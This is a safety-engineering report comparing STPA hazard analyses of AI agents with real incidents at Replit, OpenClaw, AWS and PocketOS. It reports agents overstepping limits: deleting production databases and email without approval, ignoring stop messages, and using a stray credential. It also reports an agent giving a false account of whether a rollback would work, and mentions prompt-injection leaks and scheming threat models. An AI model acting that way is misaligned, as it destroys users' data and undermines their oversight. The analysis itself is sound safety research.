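Language models now draft many hazard analyses, and one drafted the scenarios in the coding-agent study. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, by Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, applied STPA in July 2026 to a tool that uses a language model in this way. The controllers in its control structure are the language model, a layer of automatic checks, a component that compares the answers of several models, a gate that can block the export of a report, and an engineer. The structure does not include the aircraft or medical pump that the tool helps to analyse.

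The hazards include a model call that the tool never logs, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The authors derived eight principles for governing such tools from these hazards. When two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, analysed the tool, their combined output covered all eight principles, while a weaker pair covered three. But the models had the principles in their instructions, and the scoring program only searched for matching words. The runs without any principles in the instructions are more informative, and in those the weaker pair covered an average of 4.7 out of eight.

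Another result from Tetteh and colleagues bears more directly on whether an STPA can be complete. Their tool automates the systematic part of STPA. It creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model has to fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. Yet on the same three hardware systems, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 unsafe control actions per system, about four times as many as GPT-4o's 45. The difference must come from how many controllers and commands each model included and how many slots it marked as not applicable.

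### The scopes compared

The table lists the analyses by date, because a hazard published after a failure cannot count as a prediction of it. The last column shows how much of each analysis an outsider can compare with a failure.

| Date | Analysis | System and boundary | Controllers | Published detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Schulker | A question-answering system for military orders, with its interface and human checker | Search components, language model, interface and human checker | 17 unsafe control actions |
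| June 2025 | Mylius | An AI company, with the internet outside | The agent, monitoring models, supporting software and staff | Four of 18 hazards, and 15 unsafe control actions for four commands |
| December 2025 | Barrett and colleagues | Any process containing an AI, during operation, with a chat-monitoring agent as the example | People only | A table of causes, and four unsafe control actions for the example |
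| January 2026 | Doshi and colleagues | A calendar agent and three tools, with no boundary drawn | None identified | Two requirements and two specifications |
| March 2026 | Walsh and colleagues | A drone swarm and its operator, with attackers outside | Operator, agent and flight control system | Hazards, 21 attacks and one unsafe control action |
| June 2026 | Carlucci and colleagues | An AI developer's organisation | Oversight function, engineer and coding agent | Eight hazards, 22 unsafe control actions and 35 types of cause |
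| July 2026 | Tetteh and colleagues | A hazard-analysis tool, with the system it analyses outside | Language model, automatic checks, comparison component, export gate and engineer | Example hazards and eight principles |

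## How a hazard analysis can be checked against real failures

A real failure can reveal a hazard that every method of analysis missed, because no analyst picked it as an example. How much a match between an analysis and a real failure proves depends on whether the analysts already knew about the failure and whether anyone also counted the failures they missed. Engineers in other industries have compared hazard analyses with real failures, but they have seldom settled both points.

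### Checks in other industries

Google tried STPA on the reliability of its own services in a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, and the defects they found suggested that the same analysis, done at the start, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Mylius does not say whether the engineers knew about these incidents while they worked. If they did, their job was easier, because they were finding causes for known outages. Mylius also does not say how many major incidents Google had in that period, so the four could be most of them or a small part.

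*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a more recent set of workshop slides from MIT and Google, describes an analysis that took 26 engineer hours. It found seven critical flaws in a design that Google had already approved and was ready to ship. According to the slides, the analysis prevented a major outage for all users in a region. That may well be true, but it is hard to check because, once fixed, the flaws could no longer cause the outage that would have confirmed the prediction.

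In the slides, Thomas and colleagues also mention several occasions when STPA identified critical flaws weeks before the flaws caused a major outage. These would be forward tests, since the analysts could not have known about the outages in advance. But Thomas and colleagues do not name any of these cases or say how many outages came from flaws that STPA had missed.

An older success story has the same gap. In slides on STPA, Kim describes a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analyses. Two people then spent three months on an STPA and found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. The engineers evidently thought the flaws were serious, but Kim mentions no real failure that could show whether the list of flaws was complete.

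The best way to check a hazard analysis against real failures is a blind study, in which the organisers know of a real accident and the analysts do not. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the electricity industry, seems to have run one on high-pressure coolant injection, a nuclear plant's system for pumping cooling water into the reactor. Thomas, in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, describes it as a blind study of several methods to see which could identify the accident, but his slides do not give the result. EPRI's *Digital Systems Engineering Framework* says that the institute's published work showed STPA to be effective at finding unsafe control actions in digital systems, and fault trees to be effective at finding random hardware failures. That finding does not show which method identified the accident.

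EPRI's team knew the event behind another of its examples, a plant's circulating water system, because it had already evaluated the unplanned plant shutdown with a researcher from the utility. The team discussed the example in September 2013 with advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as transcribed in the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013). Two controllers ran the system, one active and one on standby. The team first used a failure modes and effects analysis, which considers the failure of one component at a time, and concluded that the standby would take over and the system would keep running. That analysis did not cover the case where the standby had failed too. A fault tree, which works backwards from the unwanted event, showed the dangerous pairs of failures straight away.

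One of the advisers, John Stetkar, then found a gap in the fault tree example. Its table covered valves that failed to open, close or stay open, but not valves that failed to stay closed. If the closed valves on the standby pumps opened by themselves, water would take a short cut through them and the plant would need extra pumps. Stetkar said the team had left out this case because it built the example around a pump that stops and has to be replaced by another. An EPRI analyst replied that the full fault tree included the missing case, but could not say why the table left it out.

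Analysts of language-model agents who start from a known event will probably cover it well but may look less carefully at everything else. Outsiders can check only what is published, and a published table can omit something the analysts considered, as may have happened when Carlucci and colleagues reduced about 250 scenarios to 35 archetypes.

In an MIT thesis, *A Systems Theoretic Application to Design for the Safety of Medical Diagnostic Devices*, Balgos (2012) used CAST to study an accident involving a diagnostic analyser. CAST is built on the same accident model as STPA but is meant for investigating accidents after they happen. Balgos compared its results with the manufacturer's original hazard analysis, which used a version of failure modes and effects analysis that also ranks failures by how critical they are. CAST found many additional hazards and led to design requirements that could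 have prevented the accident. But Balgos knew about the accident when doing the analysis and the manufacturer's analysts did not, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the method. The comparison is also not direct evidence about STPA, because Balgos used CAST.

Nuclear engineers have used a stronger design to test methods that predict human error. Teams using different methods predicted how plant crews would perform particular tasks in an accident. Real crews then carried out the tasks in a research simulator, and independent experts compared the predictions with what the crews did. In a later study, several teams used each method, which helped separate a method's weaknesses from those of the people applying it.

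A missed hazard may be the analyst's fault rather than the method's. Stetkar said that the method could have covered the standby controller's failure, but the person applying it did not. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, similarly warns that STPA users may miss critical unsafe interactions between people and technology if they lack expertise in human factors. Each published STPA of a language-model agent was done by one team on a system it chose, so a match or a miss is direct evidence about that analysis and only indirect evidence about STPA.

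### How hindsight inflates a match

Hindsight can affect the comparison at two points, first when the analysts write and again when somebody looks for a match.

Analysts who have read about an agent deleting a database will probably include a row for deleted databases, and a match with that row shows only that they had read about the failure. Splitting the comparisons by date mostly solves this problem. In a forward test, the failure happened after the analysis was published, so the analysts could not have copied it. They could still have known about an earlier failure of the same kind, as Carlucci and colleagues did with agents that get round restrictions.

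The other problem, in both forward tests and retrospective fits, is that whoever matches failures to the analysis always knows what happened. For example, UCA-7.1 in the coding-agent analysis broadly covers shell commands outside the scope of the task. It doesn't predict any particular accident, but once an agent has wiped a disk, the entry seems to have predicted it.

A long list gives the reader more chances to find an entry that seems to explain a failure. Carlucci and colleagues list 22 unsafe control actions and 35 archetypes, which make 770 possible pairs. A determined reader who could choose any of these pairs could explain almost any failure. Restricting the search to the 93 pairs that Carlucci and colleagues linked removes most of the freedom to choose a convenient explanation.

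Fixing the rules before looking for matches helps for the same reason, since the reader can no longer lower the standard for a failure that nearly fits. This only partly solves the problem, because all eight failures used for the comparison were public knowledge before the rules existed, and a rule can unintentionally favour a known case. A better test would give the analyses and the incident reports to several people separately and measure how often their grades agreed.

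### What has to match

A hazard analysis can match a failure in the loss, the hazard, the unsafe control action or the scenario. A match in only the loss or a general hazard means little, as the drone wargame showed. Matches in the unsafe control action and the scenario matter more, because an engineer needs these to decide which command to restrict and what to repair.

Five rules apply to every pair:

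- The failure comes first. The reader writes it down in STPA's own form, from accounts of the incident, before looking for a match: which controller gave or withheld which command, in what context, and for what reason.
- Roles count and names do not. The person or firm whose accounts the agent works on takes the place of the AI company in the analysis, and whoever sets the agent's tasks takes the place of the engineer.
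- Only printed entries count. A cause belongs to an unsafe control action only if the analysis links the two.
- A hazard has to describe the particular danger. Carlucci and colleagues' H-1 (excess permissions) and H-4 (mismatched safeguards) are too broad to be enough by themselves.
- Where an entry could be read either way, the pair gets the less favourable grade.

The comparison has four grades, which do not come from the STPA handbook or from any of the studies described above. An exercise from Google's training material, which Thomas and colleagues set their workshop, shows how the grades differ. In it, engineers respond to an outage by rolling a service back to its previous version. The hazards are that the service is unreachable, gives wrong or outdated data, answers too slowly, or shows data to people who should not have it. One unsafe control action is that the engineer does not roll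 back when the current version is harming users. The failures in the last column are invented.

| Grade | What the analysis contains | Invented failure of the Google service |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | The unsafe control action, with a scenario that names the cause | The engineer does not roll back because the monitoring covers the back end and the errors are at the front end. The slides list both the action and this cause |
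| Hazard-only match | The dangerous state, but no unsafe control action that produces it as it happened | Somebody changes an access setting and strangers can see customers' data. The slides list the exposure of data, but no unsafe change of settings |
| Omission inside the structure | The controller and the command, but not this way of going wrong | The engineer sees the errors and does not roll back because she takes the alert for a drill. The slides list the missing rollback, but not this cause |
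| Outside the structure | No place for the controller, process, command or affected party | Automated test traffic overloads another company's website while Google's service runs normally. The slides include neither that company nor a command to send the traffic |

Some failures could fit two grades, so the reader asks the questions in a fixed order. If none of the people harmed has a stake in the analysis, even under the rule about roles, the failure is outside the structure, regardless of which other grades it fits. Otherwise the reader checks for a full match, then a hazard-only match, then an omission inside the structure. A failure that fits none of these is also outside the structure.

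The two middle grades do not form a ranking. An analysis that names the right command and context but not the cause counts as an omission inside the structure, yet it may be closer to the truth than one that names only the hazard. Each comparison therefore has to record which part was missing as well as the grade. An analyst can fix an omission inside the structure by going through the four questions again, perhaps with a better list of causes, but has to add a new controller, command or stakeholder to the model to fix a failure outside the structure.

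The grades measure only what an analysis missed. An analysis is not marked down for listing hazards that have never led to an accident, because listing a hazard does not predict that an accident will happen by a certain date. An analyst could therefore improve the grades by listing more entries, which is one reason to require specific entries.

### Which analyses came before which failures

The table below lists the eight failures by date. EchoLeak and the GitHub leak were attacks that security researchers demonstrated, so the table gives the date the researchers disclosed them. Any pair not in the last column can only be a retrospective fit.

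| Date | Failure | Analyses published earlier, which allow a forward test |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Planted instructions make an agent publish data from a private GitHub repository | Schulker |
| June 2025 | EchoLeak: an email can make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out internal data | Schulker |
| July 2025 | An agent from the coding company Replit deletes a production database during a code freeze | Schulker |
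| December 2025 | An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) follows changes by a coding agent | Schulker, Mylius |
| February 2026 | An agent publishes an attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code | Schulker, Mylius, Barrett, Doshi |
| February 2026 | An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, keeps deleting email after its owner tells it to stop | Schulker, Mylius, Barrett, Doshi |
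| April 2026 | A coding agent deletes the production database of the software firm PocketOS | Schulker, Mylius, Barrett, Doshi, Walsh |
| July 2026 | An agent in a UK AI Security Institute test submits malicious code to a real software project | Schulker, Mylius, Barrett, Doshi, Walsh, Carlucci |

The table uses 4 September 2025 as the date of Mylius's analysis because the text with the printed tables carries that date. Mylius first posted the analysis in June 2025 but could have revised an entry in between, so the later date is safer. EchoLeak and the Replit deletion therefore count as retrospective for that analysis. A pair also counts as retrospective when the analysis and the failure fall in the same month. This applies to Barrett and colleagues' paper and the AWS outage, both from December 2025, and to Tetteh and colleagues' paper and the security institute's test, both from July 2026.

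Seven analyses and eight failures make 56 pairs. Of these, 24 allow a forward test, but many of those tests are of limited use. Eight involve Schulker's analysis, which covers a question-answering system that does not delete or send anything, and five involve Mylius, who printed only part of the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues' table is much fuller, but it came out after seven of the eight failures, so it can have only one forward test.

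For the other seven failures, a match with Carlucci and colleagues' table shows that STPA can represent that kind of failure, but not that the analysts would have thought of it unprompted. The same limit applies even more clearly to the match between Doshi and colleagues' analysis and the GitHub leak, because their paper cites the demonstration.

In a retrospective comparison, a miss is more informative than a match, because the analysts could have read about the failure and added it to their analysis. If the failure is still absent, they probably had not heard of it, left it out to keep the work manageable, or chose losses and a system boundary that excluded it.

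## The Replit freeze and the OpenClaw stop command

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database it had been told to leave alone. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting its user's email while she told it to stop. Both users gave their instructions in plain English, through the same chat they used to assign work.

### A deletion during a code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a Replit platform on which people build programs by describing them to an agent. The project was under a "code and action freeze", so nothing in the live system was supposed to change, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. It ran commands against the live database anyway and, Fortune reported, wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

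When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. The empty results may help explain the command, since they can make a database look already damaged. But a language model composes such an explanation afterwards, and it may not match what produced the command. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He then recovered the data manually. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such statements from the agent.

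Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development, where programmers build and test, had been able to delete data from production, the live system. Replit responded by automatically separating development and production databases and improving its rollback systems. It also began work on a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without putting the code at risk. This mode was still unfinished, which suggests that Lemkin had no setting to enforce his freeze and could only tell the agent about it.

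In STPA's terms, the agent gave a destructive command to the production database during a freeze and without approval. It could do so because it had access to production. The reason it gave the command is still unknown.

### An inbox and four messages

OpenClaw runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used it for weeks on a small test inbox. She then used it on her real inbox, asking it to suggest what to archive or delete and adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails without asking.

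The programmer Simon Willison reproduced Yue's posts about the incident on his blog. In the screenshot that Willison (2026) describes, the agent reported each command as it ran, and the notes in the commands included "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue asked at 6:00 pm what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" a minute later, then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes there.

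Yue attributes the failure to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software replaces older material with a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that she had given the instruction only in the chat. OpenClaw also keeps a memory file that survives compaction, and the agent wrote her rule into it after the incident.

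Compaction probably explains at least part of the failure, but Yue was not sure that it explained all of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. When she asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait for approval, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", but this doesn't settle the matter because her question had restated the instruction.

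It is also unclear how many emails were permanently lost. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 AI incidents, reports that more than 200 were irreversibly deleted. But The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes the agent as saying that it had trashed and archived the messages. Archived email still exists, and trashed email can usually be recovered for a while, so Yue may have been able to get much of it back.

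### Why the stop messages failed

OpenClaw already had an emergency stop that worked without the model's help. A user could abort the run by sending "/stop" or one of six words (stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt), but the word had to be the entire message. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the days after the incident, shows that the old check trimmed the spaces around a message, put it in lower case and looked for an exact match. None of Yue's messages matched. Even "stop!" would have failed because of the exclamation mark.

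OpenClaw treated a message that failed this check as ordinary chat. Its *Command Queue* (2026), a documentation page dated 3 January, says that by default the program collected messages that arrived during a run and passed them to the model after the run ended. If Yue had kept that default, the model did not receive her messages while it was deleting her email. Her exact version and settings are not public, so this explanation is likely but not certain.

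The program could also "steer", that is, hand new messages to the model partway through a run. OpenClaw's *Command queue*, a later version of the same page, lists steering as the default, but a new message still waits until the model's current tool calls have finished. A single command that loops through an inbox could therefore empty it before the model reads "stop".

Within days OpenClaw added more stop phrases. The code change still included a test to confirm that "do not do that" would *not* stop the agent, but the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026) list that phrase among the additions, along with stop words in other languages.

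| Yue's message | Stopped the agent before the change | Stops it after the change |
|---|---|---|
| What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing | No | No |
| Do not do that | No | Yes |
| Stop don't do anything | No | Yes |
| STOP OPENCLAW | No | Yes |

The stop phrase still has to be the whole message. The code change does not include "Stop deleting my email", so a user who typed that would probably be in the same position as Yue.

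### Whether a prompt is a control action

Wang and colleagues view a prohibition typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others, with the same standing as every other instruction in the chat. On this view, neither user gave an order, though both thought they had. An analyst who agrees might hesitate to draw Lemkin's freeze as a control action.

STPA allows a chat message to count as a control action, because an arrow in the control structure does not mean that the recipient obeys. Carlucci and colleagues accordingly list "chat commands" as CA-2, one of the engineer's three commands to the agent. On this reading, the agent is a controlled process. Lemkin gave the right command at the right time, so he did nothing unsafe, and the analyst has to explain why the command had no effect. That explanation belongs in Thomas's fourth class of scenario, in which the process receives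 the command but does not respond as expected.

On the other reading, the freeze is information in the agent's context, alongside the task, the query results and any text strangers have managed to insert. The agent is then the controller, and its unsafe control action is running a destructive command while a freeze is in force. If the agent had the freeze in its context and still deleted the database, it made the wrong decision despite correct feedback. In Yue's case, the instruction had probably disappeared from the context, so the agent was working from a faulty picture of its task.

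The two readings lead to different repairs. An analyst who treats the prompt as a command will ask whether it arrives, and could discover that OpenClaw holds messages back until a run is over. One who treats it as information will ask what happens if the agent decides wrongly, and will look for another controller that can prevent the damage. Replit's separation of databases is a repair of this second kind, since it works whatever the agent decides. Writing a rule into a memory file protects the rule from compaction, but the agent can still break it, as the PocketOS agent later broke its own written rules.

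An STPA needs both readings, because an agent is both a controlled process and a controller. Safety depends on whether a command takes effect without the agent's agreement. Killing a process does, as does revoking a password if the revocation works, but a freeze stated in a prompt depends on the agent complying. A safety case that relies on such a freeze therefore needs evidence of how often the agent complies, including late in a long session when the software has already summarised the early messages.

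OpenClaw complicates the drawing further because its chat window carried both kinds of command. The program handled "Stop" by ending the run, but "Stop don't do anything" went to the model, or to the queue in front of it. A control structure with one arrow labelled "chat commands" would not show this difference, and the app did not show Yue that her messages had failed to trigger the emergency stop. The separate enforcement program that Doshi and colleagues propose would avoid the problem for approvals, because an instruction to wait would no longer depend on the model's memory.

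### The coding-agent analysis and the Replit deletion

Any match with Carlucci and colleagues' analysis is retrospective. Their closest entry for Replit is UCA-7.1, in which the agent executes shell commands beyond the scope of its task. The entry covers the deletion because nobody had asked for it, and would have covered it even if there had been no freeze.

The table has no entry for the freeze. Because its timing cell for shell commands is blank, it also wouldn't cover an agent that, during the freeze, made a change Lemkin had asked for earlier. An entry such as "executes shell commands while a freeze is in force" would have filled the cell and been easier to test than UCA-7.1.

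The causes fit less well. The table links UCA-7.1 to archetype 9, a misreading of the task's scope, and to archetype 13, information from the wrong context. A misreading is hard to reconcile with repeated instructions to change nothing. Archetype 13 would fit if the agent had mistaken the production database for a development copy, but no source reports that. Archetype 10, in which finishing the task outweighs a stop signal, is more plausible, since a freeze is a standing stop signal. But the table links archetype 10 to writing code and to the engineer's late chat commands, not to shell commands.

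The deletion is therefore an **omission inside the structure**. The analysis includes the controller, the command and a broad version of the unsafe control action, but no cause that fits the evidence. It also lacks a cause for the other reading, which would fall under UCA-2.1. That entry covers chat commands that the engineer should give but does not, and in Thomas's scheme it also covers commands that the engineer gives without effect. The table links UCA-2.1 to six archetypes, but none comes from the fourth class, which would include an agent that receives an instruction and ignores it.

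The analysis does better on prevention. Its first constraint for H-1 limits the agent to the permissions its current task needs, which would have kept a development agent away from the production database. But Replit was responsible for that separation, and the control structure includes no vendor because the company in the analysis builds its own agent. OpenClaw's users also depended on its developers, since the list of stop words was in the program's code.

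### The coding-agent analysis and the OpenClaw deletion

UCA-6.3b mentions a stop command, but it covers only an agent that goes on writing code, and Yue's agent was running shell commands. Archetype 10, one of the causes of UCA-6.3b, also applies only if the stop signal reached the agent, which it probably did not in this case.

UCA-1.3a is a better match. In it, the engineer kills the instance too late, after the model has refused several commands. This is almost exactly what happened at 6:03, with Yue in the engineer's place. The table lists six possible causes for the entry, including slow approval procedures, delayed feedback and a process that has moved to another machine, but none is a stop message that the software fails to recognise or holds back.

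Archetype 23, shutdown that needs the target's cooperation, is a closer match. Once the program had treated Yue's messages as ordinary chat, they could work only if the model read and obeyed them. But the archetype describes a kill mechanism that depends on cooperation, and OpenClaw's did not, because the single word "stop" would have ended the run. The table also links archetype 23 only to UCA-1.1, in which the engineer does not kill an unresponsive model.

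Archetype 25, in which an active process or a sequencing requirement prevents a command from executing, best fits the queue, because a queued message has to wait for the current run to end. The table links this archetype to killing an instance too early and to leaving excess permissions in place, but not to killing one too late. The OpenClaw deletion would have been a full match if the table had included that link, so the grade is again an omission inside the structure.

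The analysis has another gap, which concerns how the deletion started, before Yue sent any stop message. Carlucci and colleagues mention in their description of the company that compaction loses information, but none of the 35 archetypes covers an agent that loses an instruction this way. Archetype 9 describes the outcome, a task that looks broader to the agent than its user intended, but attributes it to misinterpretation. Since Carlucci and colleagues knew about compaction, they probably missed this cause when they moved from describing the system to generating scenarios. An analyst who asked how the agent could lose each chat command would have had the answer in the system description.

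### The other analyses

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) is another published analysis that predates both incidents. The control action it analyzes is data scientists modifying language models that call other software. This analysis appears below with the seven already described.

| Analysis | Replit, July 2025 | OpenClaw, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Schulker | Outside the structure (forward) | Outside the structure (forward) |
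| *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* | Outside the structure (forward) | Outside the structure (forward) |
| Mylius | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Omission inside the structure (forward) |
| Barrett and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Omission inside the structure (forward) |
| Doshi and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (forward) |
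| Walsh and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (retrospective) |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Omission inside the structure (retrospective) | Omission inside the structure (retrospective) |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Outside the structure (retrospective) | Outside the structure (retrospective) |

Many of these misses are weak evidence of a flaw in the analyses. Schulker's system answers questions and Tetteh and colleagues' tool writes hazard analyses, so there was no reason to include a deleted database in either case. Walsh and colleagues' attacking team listed a drone that becomes uncontrollable, but that hazard concerns the aircraft rather than the agent directing it. Doshi and colleagues' two requirements cover neither deletion nor a way of stopping the agent.

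The agent in Mylius's analysis, much like Replit's agent, reads and writes code, and the AI company that deploys it can shut the deployment down. But the analysis addresses code theft by an agent that may be scheming, and none of its printed entries has the agent destroying data. In both incidents the damage was visible. Yue's agent posted its commands in the chat as it ran them, and Replit's agent admitted the deletion, though it was wrong about the rollback. If the printed tables were already in the June 2025 version, the Replit comparison is a forward test too, with the same result.

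Among the forward tests, Barrett and colleagues come closest to Yue's case with their entry for people who take an inadequate agent out of operation too late. The entry fits in general terms, but the managers in their example are slow to decide. Yue decided within a minute or so and lost time because her decision did not reach the software.

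## The AWS outage and the PocketOS deletion

Replit's agent could wipe a live database because it had access to production. Too much access also contributed to two later failures. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, a coding agent used an engineer's permissions, which were broader than they should have been. At the software firm PocketOS, an agent found a credential that nobody had meant it to use.

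### Two accounts of the AWS outage

The agent at AWS was Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* dates the outage to mid-December 2025. Amazon wrote an internal report but never published it, so the details come from the Financial Times, which spoke to four unnamed people familiar with the matter, and from Amazon's reply.

PC Gamer quotes the newspaper's sources as saying that engineers let Kiro resolve an issue without intervening, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the setup in which the service was running. Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can work under). According to The Decoder, Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

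| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What went wrong | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Somebody had misconfigured a role |
| The part AI played | Engineers left the agent to fix the problem alone | A coincidence, since any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same issue |
| Other incidents | At least one more outage involving AI tools | No second event affected AWS |

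The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment, and the sources said nothing that rules out a misconfigured role. Amazon is right that the same role would have let a person delete the environment, but that does not show that an engineer would have chosen to. An STPA can include both causes, because leaving the permissions too broad and deleting the environment are unsafe control actions by different controllers.

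The outage was small by either account. It affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The company's new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access.

### The coding-agent analysis and the AWS outage

Carlucci and colleagues published their analysis six months after the outage, so any match is retrospective. Amazon's explanation closely matches H-1, in which an agent has more permissions than its task requires, and UCA-3.1, in which the engineer does not change permissions when the model has too many.

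A full match also needs the reason nobody reduced the permissions. The table links UCA-3.1 to five archetypes:

- Archetype 4: the controller knows the safe action but would pay a price for taking it.
- Archetype 17: the information exists, but the controller's usual view does not display it.
- Archetype 18: the controller relies on an out-of-date picture.
- Archetype 21: an old credential still works after the permissions have changed.
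- Archetype 25: something blocks the change.

"Broader permissions than expected" suggests that nobody knew how much access the role gave, which would fit archetype 17 or 18. But Amazon has not said how the role came to be misconfigured or why nobody noticed. Because the evidence is ambiguous, the grade is an **omission inside the structure**, with only the cause missing. That gap may be in the public record rather than in the analysis. If Amazon's internal report showed that the engineer's usual screens hid the extent of the role's permissions, this would be a full match.

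The deletion itself is harder to classify under UCA-7.1 (shell commands beyond the task) because the press accounts do not include Kiro's instructions. If an engineer told Kiro to fix the problem by any means, deleting the environment was arguably within the task.

It is also unclear who should have acted. In UCA-3.1 the engineer controls the agent's permissions, whereas at AWS the engineer's own role had the excess permissions. The engineer could have run Kiro under a narrower role, but fixing the broad one was probably the job of whoever manages access at AWS, and the STPA has no such controller. Carlucci and colleagues did find this gap with STECA, one of the paper's two companion methods. They could not identify anyone in the public record who owns the policy on what a deployed model may access, or who checks how that access grows over time. Using FRAM, the other companion method, they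 described a pattern in which exceptions to the permission rules accumulate over weeks and months, each reasonable when granted. Either finding might have led an analyst to the AWS problem sooner than the STPA table would have.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Crane, described the incident in detail the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.

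1. The agent met a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway.
2. It looked for a token, a string that lets a program log in, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
3. It sent one delete request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The API accepted the token and asked for no confirmation.
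4. The volume held the production database. Its backups were in the same volume and disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. Crane, writing on the Saturday, also put it on the previous afternoon, although Good Morning America (2026) implies that it happened on a Saturday.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. This explanation may be no more reliable than the one Replit's agent gave, though it is consistent with the task. The agent also quoted two of its instructions. One was never to guess, which it had broken. The other forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that keeps the history of a codebase, so read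 literally, this rule did not cover a request to a hosting provider.

On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings made since then from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### What Railway recovered and changed

Railway recovered the data. Crane announced this on the Sunday, and Railway's head of solutions confirmed that the customer was running again with all of its data (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups, and the deletion did not affect them. Accounts that stop at Crane's first post therefore overstate the permanent loss, although the incident did disrupt the rental firms.

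Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said publicly that Railway restored the data 30 minutes after the two of them got in touch. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. PocketOS apparently spent most of the weekend without data that Railway could have restored in half an hour.

Abdelwahab reports that Railway has already made two changes. The dashboard had always held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the API carried them out immediately. The API now waits 48 hours too. Railway also now delays deleting a volume's backups.

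A third change, to how customers create tokens, was still only planned. Crane had complained that every token gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway does offer tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, and that the token in this case covered the whole account because the creation process did not make the choice clear. Both have a point, because a token restricted to staging should have blocked the deletion, but none of the three narrower types is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

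Cursor and Anthropic had announced nothing comparable when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) covered the recovery.

### The coding-agent analysis and the PocketOS deletion

PocketOS takes the place of the AI company here, so Carlucci and colleagues' analysis includes a stake for at least one of the harmed parties, though not for the rental firms. The agent sent its request from a shell, and nobody had asked for a deletion, which fits UCA-7.1.

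The two causes linked to UCA-7.1 fit the incident only in part. In archetype 9, the agent understands its task too broadly. Abdelwahab gives much the same explanation of the incident, that the agent decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. This explains why the agent attempted the deletion, but not why it did so much damage. If the volume had served only staging, PocketOS would have lost some test data. The damage came from the agent's mistaken belief about what the volume contained, which neither cause covers. Archetype 13 comes nearest, but it requires accurate information from another context, and this agent was guessing.

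UCA-3.1 also looks promising, especially with archetype 17, because Crane did not know what the token could do. But nobody had granted the token to the agent, so an engineer who reviewed a list of the agent's permissions every day would not have found it there. To revoke the excess permissions before the agent used them, as the second safety constraint for H-1 requires, PocketOS would have had to search its files for forgotten tokens and find out from Railway what each one allowed.

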